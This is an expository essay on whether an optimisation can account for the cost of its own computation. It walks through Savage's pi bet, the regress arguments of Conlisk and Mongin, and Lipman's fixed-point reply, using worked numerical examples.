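# The cost of computation in decision-making: why an optimisation leaves out its own cost

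## What it costs to work out a decision

The cost of computation in decision-making is whatever a person or a machine uses up in working out what to do, not in then doing it. Examples are the two hours a traveller spends comparing flights to save $15 and the money a company spends renting computers overnight to plan the next day's deliveries. Most formal theories of rational choice leave this cost out. They describe which option is best, given what the decision-maker knows and wants, and assume that finding it takes no time or other resources.

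The standard theory of this kind is expected utility theory. For each option, the decision-maker lists the possible outcomes and gives each one a number for how good it would be (its utility) and another for how likely it is. They then multiply the two numbers for each outcome and add up the products. The best option is the one with the highest total. Take a ticket with one chance in ten of winning $100. For someone who values every dollar equally, the ticket is worth $10, so they should prefer it to $9 in cash but not to $11.

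This rule defines the best option but gives no quick way of finding it. For example, if a van has to call at 20 addresses and end up where it started, the best route is easy to define as the shortest one. But there are about 60 million billion different round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly two years to check them all. More efficient methods solve a case of this size within seconds. The amount of computation therefore depends on the method as well as the problem, and somebody has to choose the method. Here, a decision procedure means any method that ends in the choice of an action, from a guess to a long calculation.

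### What computation uses up

Computation takes time, and how much a delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. An hour hardly matters to someone choosing next summer's holiday, but it matters a great deal to an ambulance dispatcher. Computation also takes memory, which programmers can often trade against time, for instance by storing old results so that the machine need not work them out again. It takes energy too. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature gives off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961 and that ordinary chips exceed many times over. The electricity and hardware cost money. A machine working on one problem is also unavailable for others, so running a computation means giving up the best other use of the machine during that time.

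The price of working something out is falling fast for AI systems. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured what it costs an AI system to reach a fixed level of performance on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has dropped by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. Spending has nevertheless gone up. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, reports that researchers at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, have recently been doubling their use of coding agents (AI programs that write and run software) roughly every month, measured at the prices outside customers pay. One company's researchers are an unusual sample, and nothing doubles every month for long. Still, how much computation to buy has become a bigger question for these researchers, even though each unit has become very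 cheap.

### Deciding, and deciding how to decide

Once these costs count, a person has to decide how to deliberate as well as what to do. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a philosophical paper about agents with limited powers of thought, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description, the options are amounts of money, and the saver has a model of the likely effects of each amount. But people normally deliberate before choosing an amount, and they can do so in different ways, so a fuller description adds those ways to the list of options.

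The object level is the decision about what to do in the world, which in this example is how much money to save. The metalevel is the decision about how, or how long, to think about that. The saver might repeat last year's figure, which takes almost no time, spend a weekend with a spreadsheet, or pay an adviser $500. The fee reduces the money available to save, so the two levels can't be fully separated. If the adviser's improvements to the plan are worth less than the fee, the saver ends up worse off.

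Choosing among the ways of thinking also uses resources. The resources used to choose or control computations, rather than to carry them out, are called overhead. If the saver spends an evening reading reviews of financial advisers, that evening is overhead, but the adviser's fee is not, because it pays for the computation itself.

Economists already knew this. Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational where "deliberation and estimation cost more than they are worth" (quoted in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*). The wording is deliberately awkward, since it seems to make the same act both rational and irrational. Herbert Simon took a different approach in 1955, starting from the limits of real decision-makers. He described them as satisficing, which means searching until they find an option that meets a preset standard and then taking it. Later psychologists wrote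 of a trade-off between the accuracy of a decision and the effort of making it.

These writers all agree that deliberation has a cost. It is harder to say where that cost belongs in a theory that only defines the best option, and one of the people who developed the theory stated this difficulty most clearly.

### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

The American statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known version of expected utility theory in 1954. Probabilities in his theory are personal, meaning that they measure how confident a particular person is, as shown by the bets that person would accept. In 1967 Savage published a list of difficulties with the theory, one of which concerned a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi.

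Each digit of pi follows from the definition of pi by arithmetic. Suppose the digit being bet on is 7, though the bettor has never worked it out. The bettor is certain of the definition and the rules of arithmetic, and "the digit is 7" follows from them. In Savage's theory, if one statement follows from another, a person must be at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. So the bettor must already be certain that the digit is 7, and must bet accordingly. A real person can comply only by computing the digit, and Savage pointed out that this would be a waste whenever the computation costs more than the prize.

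The assumption here is logical omniscience, meaning that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. It is easy to miss because the consequences in textbook examples with dice and urns are obvious to anybody. Hacking (1988), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, stressed that the difficulty is general and not specific to pi or mathematics. It arises wherever a person has not noticed that a hypothesis follows from the evidence.

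Hacking also distinguished Savage's case from a worse one. There is a known method for finding a digit of pi, but it can take too much computation. In other cases, nobody has a method for finding out whether the hypothesis follows from the evidence, or somebody has one but the person making the decision cannot get at it. That person cannot follow the advice to compute the answer because they have no method to carry out. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method exists for one standard system of logic. The amount of computation required is thus the mildest of the obstacles that keep people from working out the consequences of what they know, though it is enough to cause trouble.

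Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by including the cost of thinking in it, "or would that entail paradox?" Hacking's answer was to tie probabilities to what a person actually knows instead of to everything that follows from that knowledge. It isn't obvious why including the cost would lead to a paradox, because the calculations look harmless.

Let the prize be $100 for naming the digit correctly, with no penalty for a wrong answer. A guess is free and has one chance in ten of being right, so it is worth $10 on average. A computation that costs *c* dollars and is sure to find the digit is worth 100 − *c*. It beats guessing when

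100 − *c* > 10, that is, when *c* < 90.

The limit is $90 rather than $100 because the bettor who computes gives up a guess worth $10 on average. If computing costs $95, the bettor gains $5 by computing but would gain $10 on average by guessing. In general, if the prize is *V*, a guess succeeds with probability *p* and the computation succeeds with probability *q*, then computing is worthwhile when its cost *c* is less than (*q* − *p*) × *V*. For this bet, a program with a one in twenty chance of returning a wrong digit is worth running only if it costs less than $85.

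The bettor arrived at the probability of one in ten by treating all ten digits as equally likely, but nine of those possibilities contradict arithmetic. Savage's theory does not allow this. It requires the bettor to give the right digit probability one and every other digit probability zero. A bettor who did so would pay nothing for the computation, since it could only confirm what the bettor was already certain of. Any bettor who finds the computation worth buying has therefore already violated the theory.

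There is also a reason for the rules. Someone who rates every digit at one in ten will think it fair to sell, for $10, a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7. If the digit is 7, the seller loses $90 in every possible state of affairs. Probability theorists usually treat a logically certain loss as a sign of an irrational set of beliefs, but this seller's only fault was not spending $200 to answer a question worth $100.

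### When the cost is unknown too

The example is also simplified in that the bettor knows *c*. People often do not know how long a piece of thinking will take until they have done it, and the same is true of many computer programs.

Suppose the computation will cost either $30 or $170, and the bettor thinks the two equally likely. The average is $100, which is above the limit of $90, so on those facts alone the bettor should guess. But the bettor could also pay an expert *e* dollars to say which cost is the true one, and then compute only if it is $30. Or the bettor could start computing and give up if it isn't finished when the bill reaches $30. The table shows the average result of each policy in dollars.

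| Policy | If the cost is $30 | If the cost is $170 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compute, whatever it costs | 70 | −70 | 0 |
| Pay for an estimate, then decide | 70 − *e* | 10 − *e* | 40 − *e* |
| Start, and give up at $30 | 70 | −20 | 25 |

Buying the expert's estimate is better than guessing immediately if the fee is below $30. But starting and giving up is worth $25, so buying the estimate is the best choice only if the fee is below $15. At a fee of $20, the estimate would be correct and useful, but the bettor would do better to start and give up without buying it.

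Giving up at $30 is painful in this example because an unfinished calculation of a distant digit is worth nothing. Until the program reaches the digit, the bettor has spent the money and can still only guess among all ten possibilities. In many other problems, a partial computation is useful. A program planning the van's round can begin with any route that visits all the addresses and then keep swapping stops to shorten it, so the driver can interrupt it after a second or an hour and still have a route to drive. Such a program is called an anytime algorithm because it can be stopped at any moment and will return the best answer found so far. The driver doesn't have to commit to the whole computation in advance and can decide when to stop after seeing some progress, although checking the progress and judging whether to continue also takes resources.

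Drawing up the bettor's table is itself metalevel work. It required two possible costs, the odds between them and the expert's fee. A bettor who does not know the fee faces the same problem one level up, which is the start of a regress. The table also leaves out the effort of drawing it up. With a fee of $10, the best policy is to pay for the estimate, which comes out $20 ahead of a plain guess on average. If the bettor's time is worth $40 an hour and the table took half an hour, finding the best policy cost $20, which cancels the gain.

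## The regress argument: each optimisation leaves out its own cost

The bettor could add the half hour to the table as one more cost. But working out the longer table would also take time, which that table would leave out. A third table could include the time spent on the second, but not the time spent on itself. According to the regress argument, anyone who looks for the decision that is best after all costs, including the cost of looking, ends up in a series like this.

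The argument needs very little mathematics. A decision-maker has some options and a utility U(*a*) for each option *a*, and wants to

maximise U(*a*).

Finding the answer uses resources, so a more careful decision-maker subtracts them and tries to

maximise U(*a*) − C(*a*),

where C(*a*) is the cost of the calculation that leads to *a*. Now write U′(*a*) for the difference U(*a*) − C(*a*). The task is to maximise U′(*a*), which has the same form as the original task: there is a list of options with a number for each, and someone has to find the largest number. That search has a cost of its own, C′. It is missing from U′, which contains only the cost of solving the original problem. Subtracting C′ gives a third problem with a cost C″, and so on without end.

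Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set the argument out in this form and add a second objection: the problem at each metalevel is typically harder than the one below. An agent without the resources to maximise U has no obvious way to maximise U − C. They conclude that no agent can ever fully know what resources its own thinking uses. They think agents can still reason about their reasoning, but that this cannot formally define what a decision-maker with limited resources ought to do.

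### How economists met the problem

Savage saw the difficulty in 1954, well before he wrote about the digit of pi. He considered treating calculation as an act that a person has to decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, collected this and other early remarks. The economist Sidney Winter, for example, wrote in 1975 that an optimisation covering all considerations, including its own costs, "may involve the logical difficulties of self-reference".

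Savage worried about an endless series of problems, while Winter worried about a single problem that contains itself. An endless series isn't necessarily contradictory, and neither is self-reference. The sentence "this sentence has five words", for example, refers to itself and is true. So neither worry shows, without further argument, that an optimisation must leave out its own cost.

Others noticed that people must stop the regress somewhere. Radner, in *Satisficing*, observed that a firm can try to improve how it searches for improvements, as it does when it plans its research, but at some level it is no longer useful to assume that the firm searches optimally. The economist Leif Johansen thought that the last decision in the series must rest on intuition. Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, points out that in daily life everybody stops after finitely many steps,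 so the question is why stopping there is rational.

Conlisk wrote the series as P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on, where P is the original decision problem and F adds the cost of deliberation to a problem. Solving P means finding the perfect decision, and solving F(P) means choosing how much effort to spend on approximating it.

Suppose that a manager's rule of thumb leads to a decision worth $60, and that *T* hours of thought raise the expected value to 100 − 40/(1 + *T*) dollars. An hour of thought costs $10. The perfect decision is worth $100, and the manager gets closer to it with every hour but never arrives. In F(P), the manager has to choose *T* to make

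100 − 40/(1 + *T*) − 10*T*

as large as possible. The answer is one hour, which leads to a decision worth $80 and leaves $70 after the cost of thinking. That is $10 better than the rule of thumb. But the manager needed to know how quickly thinking improves the decision, and then had to do some calculus. If this took half an hour, it cost $5, which is half of the gain and appears nowhere in the formula.

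William Baumol and Richard Quandt called a decision of this kind "optimally imperfect" in 1964. Conlisk asks why anyone who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. One possible defence is that people who repeatedly face similar problems may drift towards the right amount of effort without calculating it. But this works only if the right amount stays the same from one problem to the next and the drift ends at that amount. Conlisk nevertheless advises economists to study P and F(P) and ignore the rest of the series, because a model that includes the cost of thinking once is much better than one that leaves it out. This advice is sensible in practice, but it doesn't answer the logical question.

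In 1996 Conlisk found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail. One was by the philosopher Holly Smith. Another, Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), argues that an economist can follow the series far enough to reach a fixed point, where adding another level changes nothing. The earliest, by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser (1988), reached a much less reassuring conclusion.

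### A firm that pays its programmers

In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) restated that work as a simple model of a firm. Critics of optimisation, including Simon, had mostly argued that people can be rational without optimising. Mongin instead asked whether optimising could be irrational.

The model has a finite set E of states of the world, with at least two members, and a finite set D of decisions. In the example, the state *e* is the wage rate, the decision *d* is how much to produce, and the utility U(*e*, *d*) is the firm's profit. A rule, written *r*₁, gives a decision for every state. The best rule, *r*₁\*, is the one that gives the most profitable decision in each state:

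U(*e*, *r*₁\*(*e*)) = the maximum of U(*e*, *d*) over all decisions *d*.

So far this is ordinary optimisation. But the firm employs programmers to work out how much to produce, and it pays them the same wage as everybody else. Let C₁(*e*, *r*₁) be the cost of using rule *r*₁ in state *e*. At level 2, the firm looks in each state for the rule that maximises

U(*e*, *r*₁(*e*)) − C₁(*e*, *r*₁).

The solution, *r*₂\*, is a rule for choosing rules, which assigns a level-1 rule to each state. Using a level-2 rule also has a cost, C₂, which the firm subtracts only at level 3. In Mongin's words, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost." The construction continues in the same way, with a set of rules and a cost function at every level.

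The series converges if, from some level onwards, each new level gives the same rule as the one before. For example, if the firm finds at level 2 and every later level that the best rule is still *r*₁\*, the extra levels don't change its choice.

Whether this happens depends on the costs. Mongin assumes that, other things being equal, a rule costs more if it has more distinct outputs. This is plausible, since a firm that always makes the same amount needs less programming than one that adjusts its output to the wage. It follows that either *r*₁\* is constant, giving the same decision in every state, or the series does not converge in any state.

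Suppose that *r*₁\* is not constant. In any state *e*, the firm can reach the same decision with less computation by using the constant rule "always do *r*₁\*(*e*)". So at level 2 the firm gives up *r*₁\* and chooses a constant rule for each state. But these constant rules differ from state to state, so the level-2 rule that selects them is not constant either. The same reasoning applies to the level-2 rule at level 3, and to the level-3 rule at level 4.

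### The model with numbers

Mongin gives no figures, so the ones in this example are illustrative. The wage is either low or high, and the choice is between a large output and a small one. A large output is right when the wage is low, and a small one is right when it is high. The right decision earns 10 and the wrong one earns 6. A constant rule costs 1 to use, and a discriminating rule, whose output depends on the wage, costs 3. These costs are the same at every level of the regress.

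At level 1, the firm ignores costs and picks the matching rule, which is to choose large if the wage is low and small if it is high. This rule pays 10 at either wage.

At level 2, the firm subtracts each rule's cost. When the wage is low, the matching rule is worth 10 − 3 = 7, "always large" is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and "always small" is worth 6 − 1 = 5. So the firm should switch to "always large". When the wage is high, it should switch to "always small" for the same reason. By this calculation, the new plan is worth 9 at either wage, compared with 7 for the matching rule.

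However, this plan is also discriminating, because it gives "always large" at one wage and "always small" at the other. At level 3 the firm therefore subtracts another 3, which reduces the 9 to 6. When the wage is low, it could instead use a constant level-2 rule, "adopt 'always large' whatever the wage", and get 10 − 1 − 1 = 8. When the wage is high, it could do the same with "always small". The firm therefore replaces this plan too, but the replacement again depends on the wage.

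| Level | What the firm picks for each wage | Payoff promised | Payoff after the level's own cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The right output | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | A constant rule for the output | 9 | 6 |
| 3 | A constant rule for picking that rule | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | A constant rule for picking the one before | 7 | 4 |

Each new plan beats the previous one by 2 once the firm subtracts the previous plan's own cost: 9 against 7, then 8 against 6, then 7 against 5. But a firm that actually went up the levels and paid for each one would get poorer with each level and have nothing left at level 8.

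At every level in the table, the firm's output is the same, high when the wage is low and low when the wage is high, but its choice of rule never settles. Even at level 2, somebody has to look at the wage to know which constant rule to adopt. The firm has moved the work of looking at the wage and responding to it to a level where it has not yet charged itself for that work.

So the firm could never earn 9 at both wages. If it has to commit to one rule before it learns the wage, and both wages are equally likely, "always large" earns 9 half of the time and 5 the other half, averaging 7, the same as the matching rule. If the low wage has a 60% chance, "always large" averages 7.4 and is slightly better. When the firm chooses in advance, its choice of rule does not depend on the wage, so the step that produced the series no longer works. Mongin acknowledges that the model is special because the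 same wage affects the costs at all levels, and that the regress would otherwise have a completely different character.

The proof also depends on the phrase "other things being equal", because it works only if the constant rules cost roughly the same as one another, as they do in the example with costs of 1 and 3. Suppose instead that "always small" costs nothing, "always large" costs 5 and any discriminating rule costs 6. Rules with more outputs still cost more, as the assumption requires. When the wage is low, "always small" is worth 6, "always large" 5 and the matching rule 4. When the wage is high, "always small" is worth 10. The firm picks "always small" in both states, so its level-2 rule is constant, and the series stops there if constant rules at the higher levels all cost the same.

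### Endless series that do no harm

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar argument in 1949 against the idea that an act is intelligent only if the person first planned it intelligently. People can also plan well or badly, so the planning would itself need intelligent planning beforehand, and so on without end. Ryle thought this regress made the idea absurd.

Mongin disagrees, although he later uses a regress argument himself. His counterexample is common knowledge, a standard assumption in game theory. The rules of a game are common knowledge if every player knows them, every player knows that every player knows them, and so on without end. Nobody finds this infinite series absurd. If someone reads the rules aloud while all the players can see each other listening, that one event makes the whole series true. Game theorists can also define common knowledge without mentioning an infinite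 series.

An endless series of decisions is therefore an objection only if it fails to converge, which depends on the costs in the particular case. Suppose a large output is the right decision for the firm at both wages. "Always large" is then the best rule at level 1, and the firm has no reason to change it at level 2 or level 3. If the firm insists on checking, it still pays 1 at each level, so its total cost keeps rising, but this no longer affects what it does.

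### Three objections and Mongin's replies

Some economists told Mongin that the regress was irrelevant to judging a principle of decision. He answers that a principle should be reflectively coherent, so that it leads to the same choice whether a person applies it to the circumstances alone or also to their own way of applying it. He compares this with ethics, where one should not promote tolerance by killing the intolerant. If the firm finds by optimising that it should use the matching rule, and then that it should drop the rule because using it costs too much, it has a good reason to stop optimising in this case. Mongin accepts that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict what firms will do. Many economists want only that, so for them the objection that the regress is irrelevant may be sound.

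Others replied that people think through only a few levels, so there is no way to tell whether the whole series converges. Mongin answers that the levels don't have to be steps that someone goes through, and that an infinite number of steps can fit into a finite time if each one is short enough. His second point is weak, at least for real decision-makers, because a computer can't make its steps arbitrarily short, and the programmers in his own example cost as much at level 50 as at level 2.

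He has a better reply to the economist who describes people as optimisers. If people optimise up to level 5 and then stop, they may be optimising with the wrong cost, so the theory is not really one of optimisation. If the economist says that people also optimise at levels 6, 7 and beyond without being aware of it, the economist has to include the costs of those levels too, and so faces the same regress.

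The remaining objection was that every principle of decision has a regress, so this one can't count against optimisation in particular. Mongin agrees about the regress but not about the conclusion. A firm could follow the routine "optimise up to level 2, and above that always keep the rule from the level below". The series of rules converges because the routine allows no change after level 2. He admits that the routine may be very inefficient, but it is coherent. However, a firm can evidently get coherence just by refusing to think any further, and coherence is a poor guide to how well the firm will do. It therefore seems a weak reason to prefer such a routine to an optimisation that earns more.

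Mongin concedes that his argument is not an impossibility theorem, and that it succeeds only if the defenders of optimisation have the burden of proof. He concludes only that optimising is sometimes irrational, so it can still be rational when the costs are small or the series converges.

### What cannot be included

The claim that an optimisation "cannot include its own cost" can mean several things, and the regress argument supports some of them much better than others.

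The most modest claim is that the quantity a calculation maximises leaves out the cost of that calculation. This is true of U, U − C and every later formula in the series because of how the decision-maker builds them. But the word "automatically" in Mongin's sentence matters, because someone who already knows the cost can write it into the formula at the start.

A stronger claim is that no finite stack of optimised levels is complete. A decision-maker who optimises at levels 1 to 5 has not shown by optimisation that level 5 was worth carrying out, and adding level 6 would leave the same problem at level 6. The claim is correct, but it doesn't establish how much the omission matters. Suppose that the first calculation costs $100 and each further level costs a tenth of the one below. The infinite series then costs about $111.11, and someone who stops after three levels has left out only 11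 cents. In the firm's case the costs don't shrink, so the total has no limit.

Each level is harder than the one below if the decision-maker considers every possible rule. With two states and two decisions, there are 4 rules at level 1, then 16, 256 and 65,536 at the next three levels. But a higher level can be easier if the decision-maker considers only a few options. A delivery company that chooses between a ten-second and a one-minute run of its route planner has only two options to compare, while there are millions of billions of possible routes.

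An agent can count the cost of its own deliberation when that cost is fixed and known. If the delivery company has found that comparing the two runs always takes one second, it can subtract that second along with the time of the run it chooses. It doesn't need a further calculation, because it knew the figure before it began. The regress therefore doesn't show that an agent can never count this cost, which is the strongest claim and close to what Ortega and colleagues conclude.

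A standard problem of search shows this in more detail. Radner describes someone who looks for the highest value in a series of random draws, knows how likely each value is, and pays a constant cost per draw. The best policy is to set a target and stop at the first value that reaches it. Suppose that someone is selling a bicycle, that each offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and that it costs $2 in advertising to attract each offer. If the best offer so far is *z*, another one will beat it with probability (100 − *z*)/100, and by (100 − *z*)/2 on average if it does. One more offer is worth its cost as long as

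(100 − *z*)²/200 > 2.

The two sides are equal at *z* = 80, so the seller should accept the first offer of $80 or more. On average this takes five offers and brings in $90, or $80 after paying for advertising.

Suppose that reading each offer and comparing it with the target takes 50 cents' worth of the seller's time. This is overhead, the cost of deciding whether to go on. The seller can include it by replacing the 2 in the formula with 2.5. The target falls to about $77.64, which is also what the seller now makes on average after costs. A seller who kept the old target of $80 would average $77.50, so the correction is worth 14 cents here.

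Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, went much further and designed a program that starts with a formal description of its hardware and all its code, including the part that searches for proofs. It rewrites itself only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. Such a description can cover the machinery that does the describing without contradiction. The claim by Ortega and colleagues needs the extra premise that the agent must start a new optimisation, at a cost it does not yet know, whenever it takes account of its own costs. This premise holds for many agents but not for the seller.

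The seller's formula still leaves out the time it took to derive the target. If that time cost $5, the cost is the same whichever offer the seller accepts, so it can't affect the target. In general, the option that maximises U(*a*) − *k* also maximises U(*a*), because subtracting the same amount *k* from every option leaves their order unchanged. The same is true of a program that checks every option before it returns the best one, because the cost of running it doesn't depend on which option it returns. Including such a cost can only show whether the calculation was worth starting, compared with an alternative that avoids it.

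If a dealer offers $75 on the spot, a seller who accepts without calculating gets $75. A seller who first spends $5 working out the target learns that searching is worth $77.64 on average. Since the $5 is spent either way, this seller is right to turn the dealer down, but ends up with $72.64 on average. The seller would have done better not to calculate, but could have known this only with some idea beforehand of what the calculation would bring.

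## Lipman's reply: a choice set that contains every way of deciding

To judge in advance what a calculation will bring, a person needs beliefs about its possible results. Savage's theory does not allow any uncertainty about the result, because it assigns probability one to the true result from the start. The best-known attempt to close the regress therefore begins by changing what counts as possible.

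Hacking proposed the change in a 1967 paper. Under it, a case is possible for a person as long as that person doesn't know it to be false, even if it contradicts arithmetic. Calculation then works like any other way of learning, by ruling out cases.

About one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime, so someone who knows only this can give a randomly picked one that chance of being prime. If its last digit is odd, the even numbers are ruled out and the chance doubles to about one in 575. If the sum of its digits then shows that it isn't a multiple of three, the chance rises to about one in 380. If it is a multiple of three, it isn't prime. Whether the number is prime was fixed from the start, and the person has only learned more about it by doing the arithmetic.

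This also helps defend the person who sold a $10 ticket on a digit of pi. The seller loses $90 in every case consistent with arithmetic, but not in every case the seller considers possible. Only someone who already knows the digit can plan to exploit this, and losing a bet to a better-informed opponent doesn't show that the seller is irrational.

### Whether a mathematical fact can have a probability

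Not everyone accepts that these figures are probabilities. One in 1,150 is the share of primes among 500-digit numbers, but a particular number is either prime or not, and chance doesn't decide which. A person might also see the same number written in two ways, such as 2⁶¹ − 1 and 2,305,843,009,213,693,951, and give it a different chance of being prime each time. This violates standard probability theory, because both expressions refer to the same number.

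In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane argued instead for keeping logical omniscience as the standard and measuring how far a person falls short of it, by comparing the amount at stake with the loss an opponent could be certain to inflict. On their view, the ticket seller has made an understandable mistake, and its size can be calculated.

For someone deciding how long to think, the dispute is partly about words, because that person needs some numbers whatever they are called. But giving up logical omniscience removes the rule that tied probabilities to logic and puts little in its place. Someone who has never heard how rare primes are could give the random number a 90% chance of being prime, and nothing in the new definition of "possible" would count against it. Later work on logical induction tries to supply a standard for judging such probabilities.

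### From actions to ways of choosing them

Lipman builds on this idea of possibility. In his example, a person can either take $100 or accept a bet that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. A laptop can now test such a number in well under a second, so we'll assume that the person doesn't have one and must pay someone else for the test.

If the person believes that the number was picked at random, the gamble is worth about $199.83, and a perfect test would add only 9 cents. If the person believes that someone tossed a coin to decide whether to use a prime, the gamble is worth $100, the same as the cash. A perfect test would raise the average to $150, so it is worth up to $50. The offer and the number are the same in both cases, so to predict what the person will do, an economist has to describe how the offer looks to that person. Lipman sets out to describe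 this completely.

Lipman starts with a set of actions, D₀, which here contains "take the cash" and "take the gamble". The person is unsure how good the actions are, so there is also a set of cases, S₀, which contains "prime" and "not prime".

The next set, D₁, contains the procedures for choosing an action. A procedure begins with either an action or a computation. For each possible result of the computation, it then specifies an action or a further computation, and so on. One example is "test the number, then take the cash if it is prime and the gamble if it isn't". Acting at once is a procedure too, so D₁ includes everything in D₀.

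The person may also be unsure about the procedures. Say the coin-toss story is true and the test costs either $10 or $90, with equal odds. Testing then nets $150 − $50 = $100 on average, no better than taking the cash. These possible prices go into a further set of cases, S₁.

But uncertainty about the price creates new options. Like the bettor who could pay for an estimate, the person can ask for a quote before deciding whether to test. Testing only if the price is $10 raises the average to $120, so the quote is worth up to $20. D₂ contains this procedure and all others that use computations about S₀ and S₁. The person may not know what a quote costs, which leads to S₂ and D₃, and so on. The person can hold almost any opinions, as long as adding new options doesn't change how good the old ones seem.

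### A set that stops growing

A fixed point of an operation is something that the operation leaves unchanged. The fixed point of "halve the number and add one" is 2. Repeating the operation from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

The operation in Lipman's model takes a set of options, adds the person's uncertainty about them, and returns every way of acting or of reducing that uncertainty. A fixed point is a set that the operation returns unchanged. It already contains every way of deciding, every way of choosing between those ways, and so on. The regress stops because a decision about how to decide is a choice between members of the same set.

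Combining D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, one for each whole number, usually doesn't produce this set. Every procedure in the combined set comes from some numbered level, so its questions go up to some highest level. But a person could also reduce their uncertainty by asking a question about S₀, then one about S₁, then one about S₂, and so on without end. None of the numbered levels contains that procedure.

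Banning endless procedures doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a computation can return any whole number *n*, and the person then asks one question about S*ₙ*. This procedure has only two steps, but it belongs to no numbered level because *n* has no upper limit.

Lipman's solution is to carry on after all the whole numbers, and a series that does this is called transfinite. The idea is less strange than it sounds. Write down all the even numbers in order and then all the odd ones:

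0, 2, 4, 6, …, 1, 3, 5, 7, …

Infinitely many numbers come before 1 in this list, and none comes immediately before it, but 1 still has a definite place and 3 has the next one. Mathematicians call these places ω and ω + 1. In the series of option sets, the set at ω combines all the numbered levels, and the set at ω + 1 adds the procedures that were still missing. The construction continues in the same way, combining all the earlier sets at each place that has no immediate predecessor.

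It eventually runs out of new procedures. The reason is easiest to see with whole numbers. Any finite collection of them has a largest member, so the whole collection lies below some level before ω. Much further along, there are levels with the same property for countable collections, which are those whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any countable collection of levels before such a level lies entirely below some earlier one.

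Suppose the results of computations are finite strings of 0s and 1s, and each computation draws on finitely many levels. Then a procedure contains at most countably many computations and so draws on at most countably many levels. At one of these distant places, every procedure must therefore already have joined the series, and the set there is a fixed point. A richer language allows larger procedures, but Lipman proves an upper limit on their size for any given language, and set theory guarantees a place far enough out.

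### The limits on computation

The proof needs one restriction on what the person can compute. Without it, every group of cases would have a computation that tests whether the truth lies in that group. Georg Cantor proved that any set, even an infinite one, has more groups than members. Three cases, for instance, form eight groups, counting the empty one and the whole set. There would then always be more computations than cases, and Lipman argues that the cases could never capture everything the person might be unsure of.

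He therefore sets a limit in advance on how many levels of uncertainty one computation may use. The limit can be infinite and extremely large, so it need not exclude anything a person or machine could do.

The transfinite part seems unnecessary for real machines. If each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on a limited number of levels, and a deadline restricts the number of steps, then each procedure contains only finitely many computations. The highest level it uses is therefore a numbered one, so combining the numbered levels is enough. Lipman acknowledges this case but doesn't want to depend on it, because many problems have no obvious deadline and there always seems to be time for one more computation.

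### What the person ends up choosing

The economist builds this hierarchy, but the person in the model never has to think through it and takes whichever option in the final set seems best. Lipman sees no alternative to this assumption, since it is hard to explain why people would choose something that seems worse to them. This is a good answer to the charge that such models are inconsistent, because an economist can describe someone as both limited and optimising as long as the description of the person's options and beliefs is complete.

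A choice can be optimal in the theorem's sense and still be a bad decision, because the theorem puts no limit on how wrong the person's beliefs can be. For example, a person who feels sure that the number isn't prime will take the gamble without testing the number, and will get nothing if it is prime.

The theorem doesn't provide those beliefs either. It proves that a suitable set of options exists but doesn't show how to construct one, and it takes the person's view of the problem as given. Lipman gives an example of what this leaves unexplained. Someone with a list of 45,000 strategies will probably notice if the second is always better than the first, but may well miss it if the better one is number 20,000. A full theory would have to predict that reordering the list can change the choice.

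The last step also seems to take work, because the final set is enormous and someone has to find its most attractive member. Lipman deals with this by separating choice from evaluation. Anyone can pick an option without computing, and any effort spent on comparing options is itself a computation, so it is already in the set. By definition, then, the last step requires no computation. This ends the regress only if one option already seems best to the person choosing. The theorem doesn't guarantee that, because it concerns which options exist and not how good they seem. In an infinite set, every procedure could seem slightly worse than some other.

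Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The person can guess what a test will cost, or use another procedure to find out, but can't learn the cost from the test itself before starting it.

### Why Mongin's series behaves differently

Lipman's result is compatible with Mongin's example of a firm that kept changing its rule because each calculation left out its own cost. The two seem to conflict because convergence means something different in each. The firm's chosen rule has to stay the same from one level to the next, while Lipman's model requires only that the set of options stop growing.

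The two also treat information differently. Mongin's firm always counts the cost of looking at the wage one level too late. A firm in Lipman's model can respond to the wage only by following a procedure that finds it out, and the cost of finding it out counts towards how good the procedure seems.

When the low wage has a 60% chance, as in the earlier example, "always large" does slightly better on average than the matching rule, which costs 3 to use. The firm can't improve on this by looking at the wage before adopting a constant rule, because that also requires looking at the wage and so costs at least 3. If these are all its options and it sees them correctly, the firm chooses "always large" and has no reason to reconsider.

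Mongin and Lipman also differ in their aims, since Mongin wants to know whether optimising is rational and Lipman wants a model that predicts what people with limited rationality do. Lipman's fixed point does help with Mongin's complaint about economists who assume optimisation only up to some level, because the levels above the fixed point add nothing. But this defends the economist's assumption without giving the firm any reason to think that its calculations are worth their cost.

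### Whether anyone faces such a problem

Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, doubts that these limit problems are very relevant to the ones people face. Each extra level makes a problem take much more computation to solve, and the benefits soon shrink. People with limited powers of thought typically don't work with descriptions full of facts about their own deliberation, let alone transfinite descriptions.

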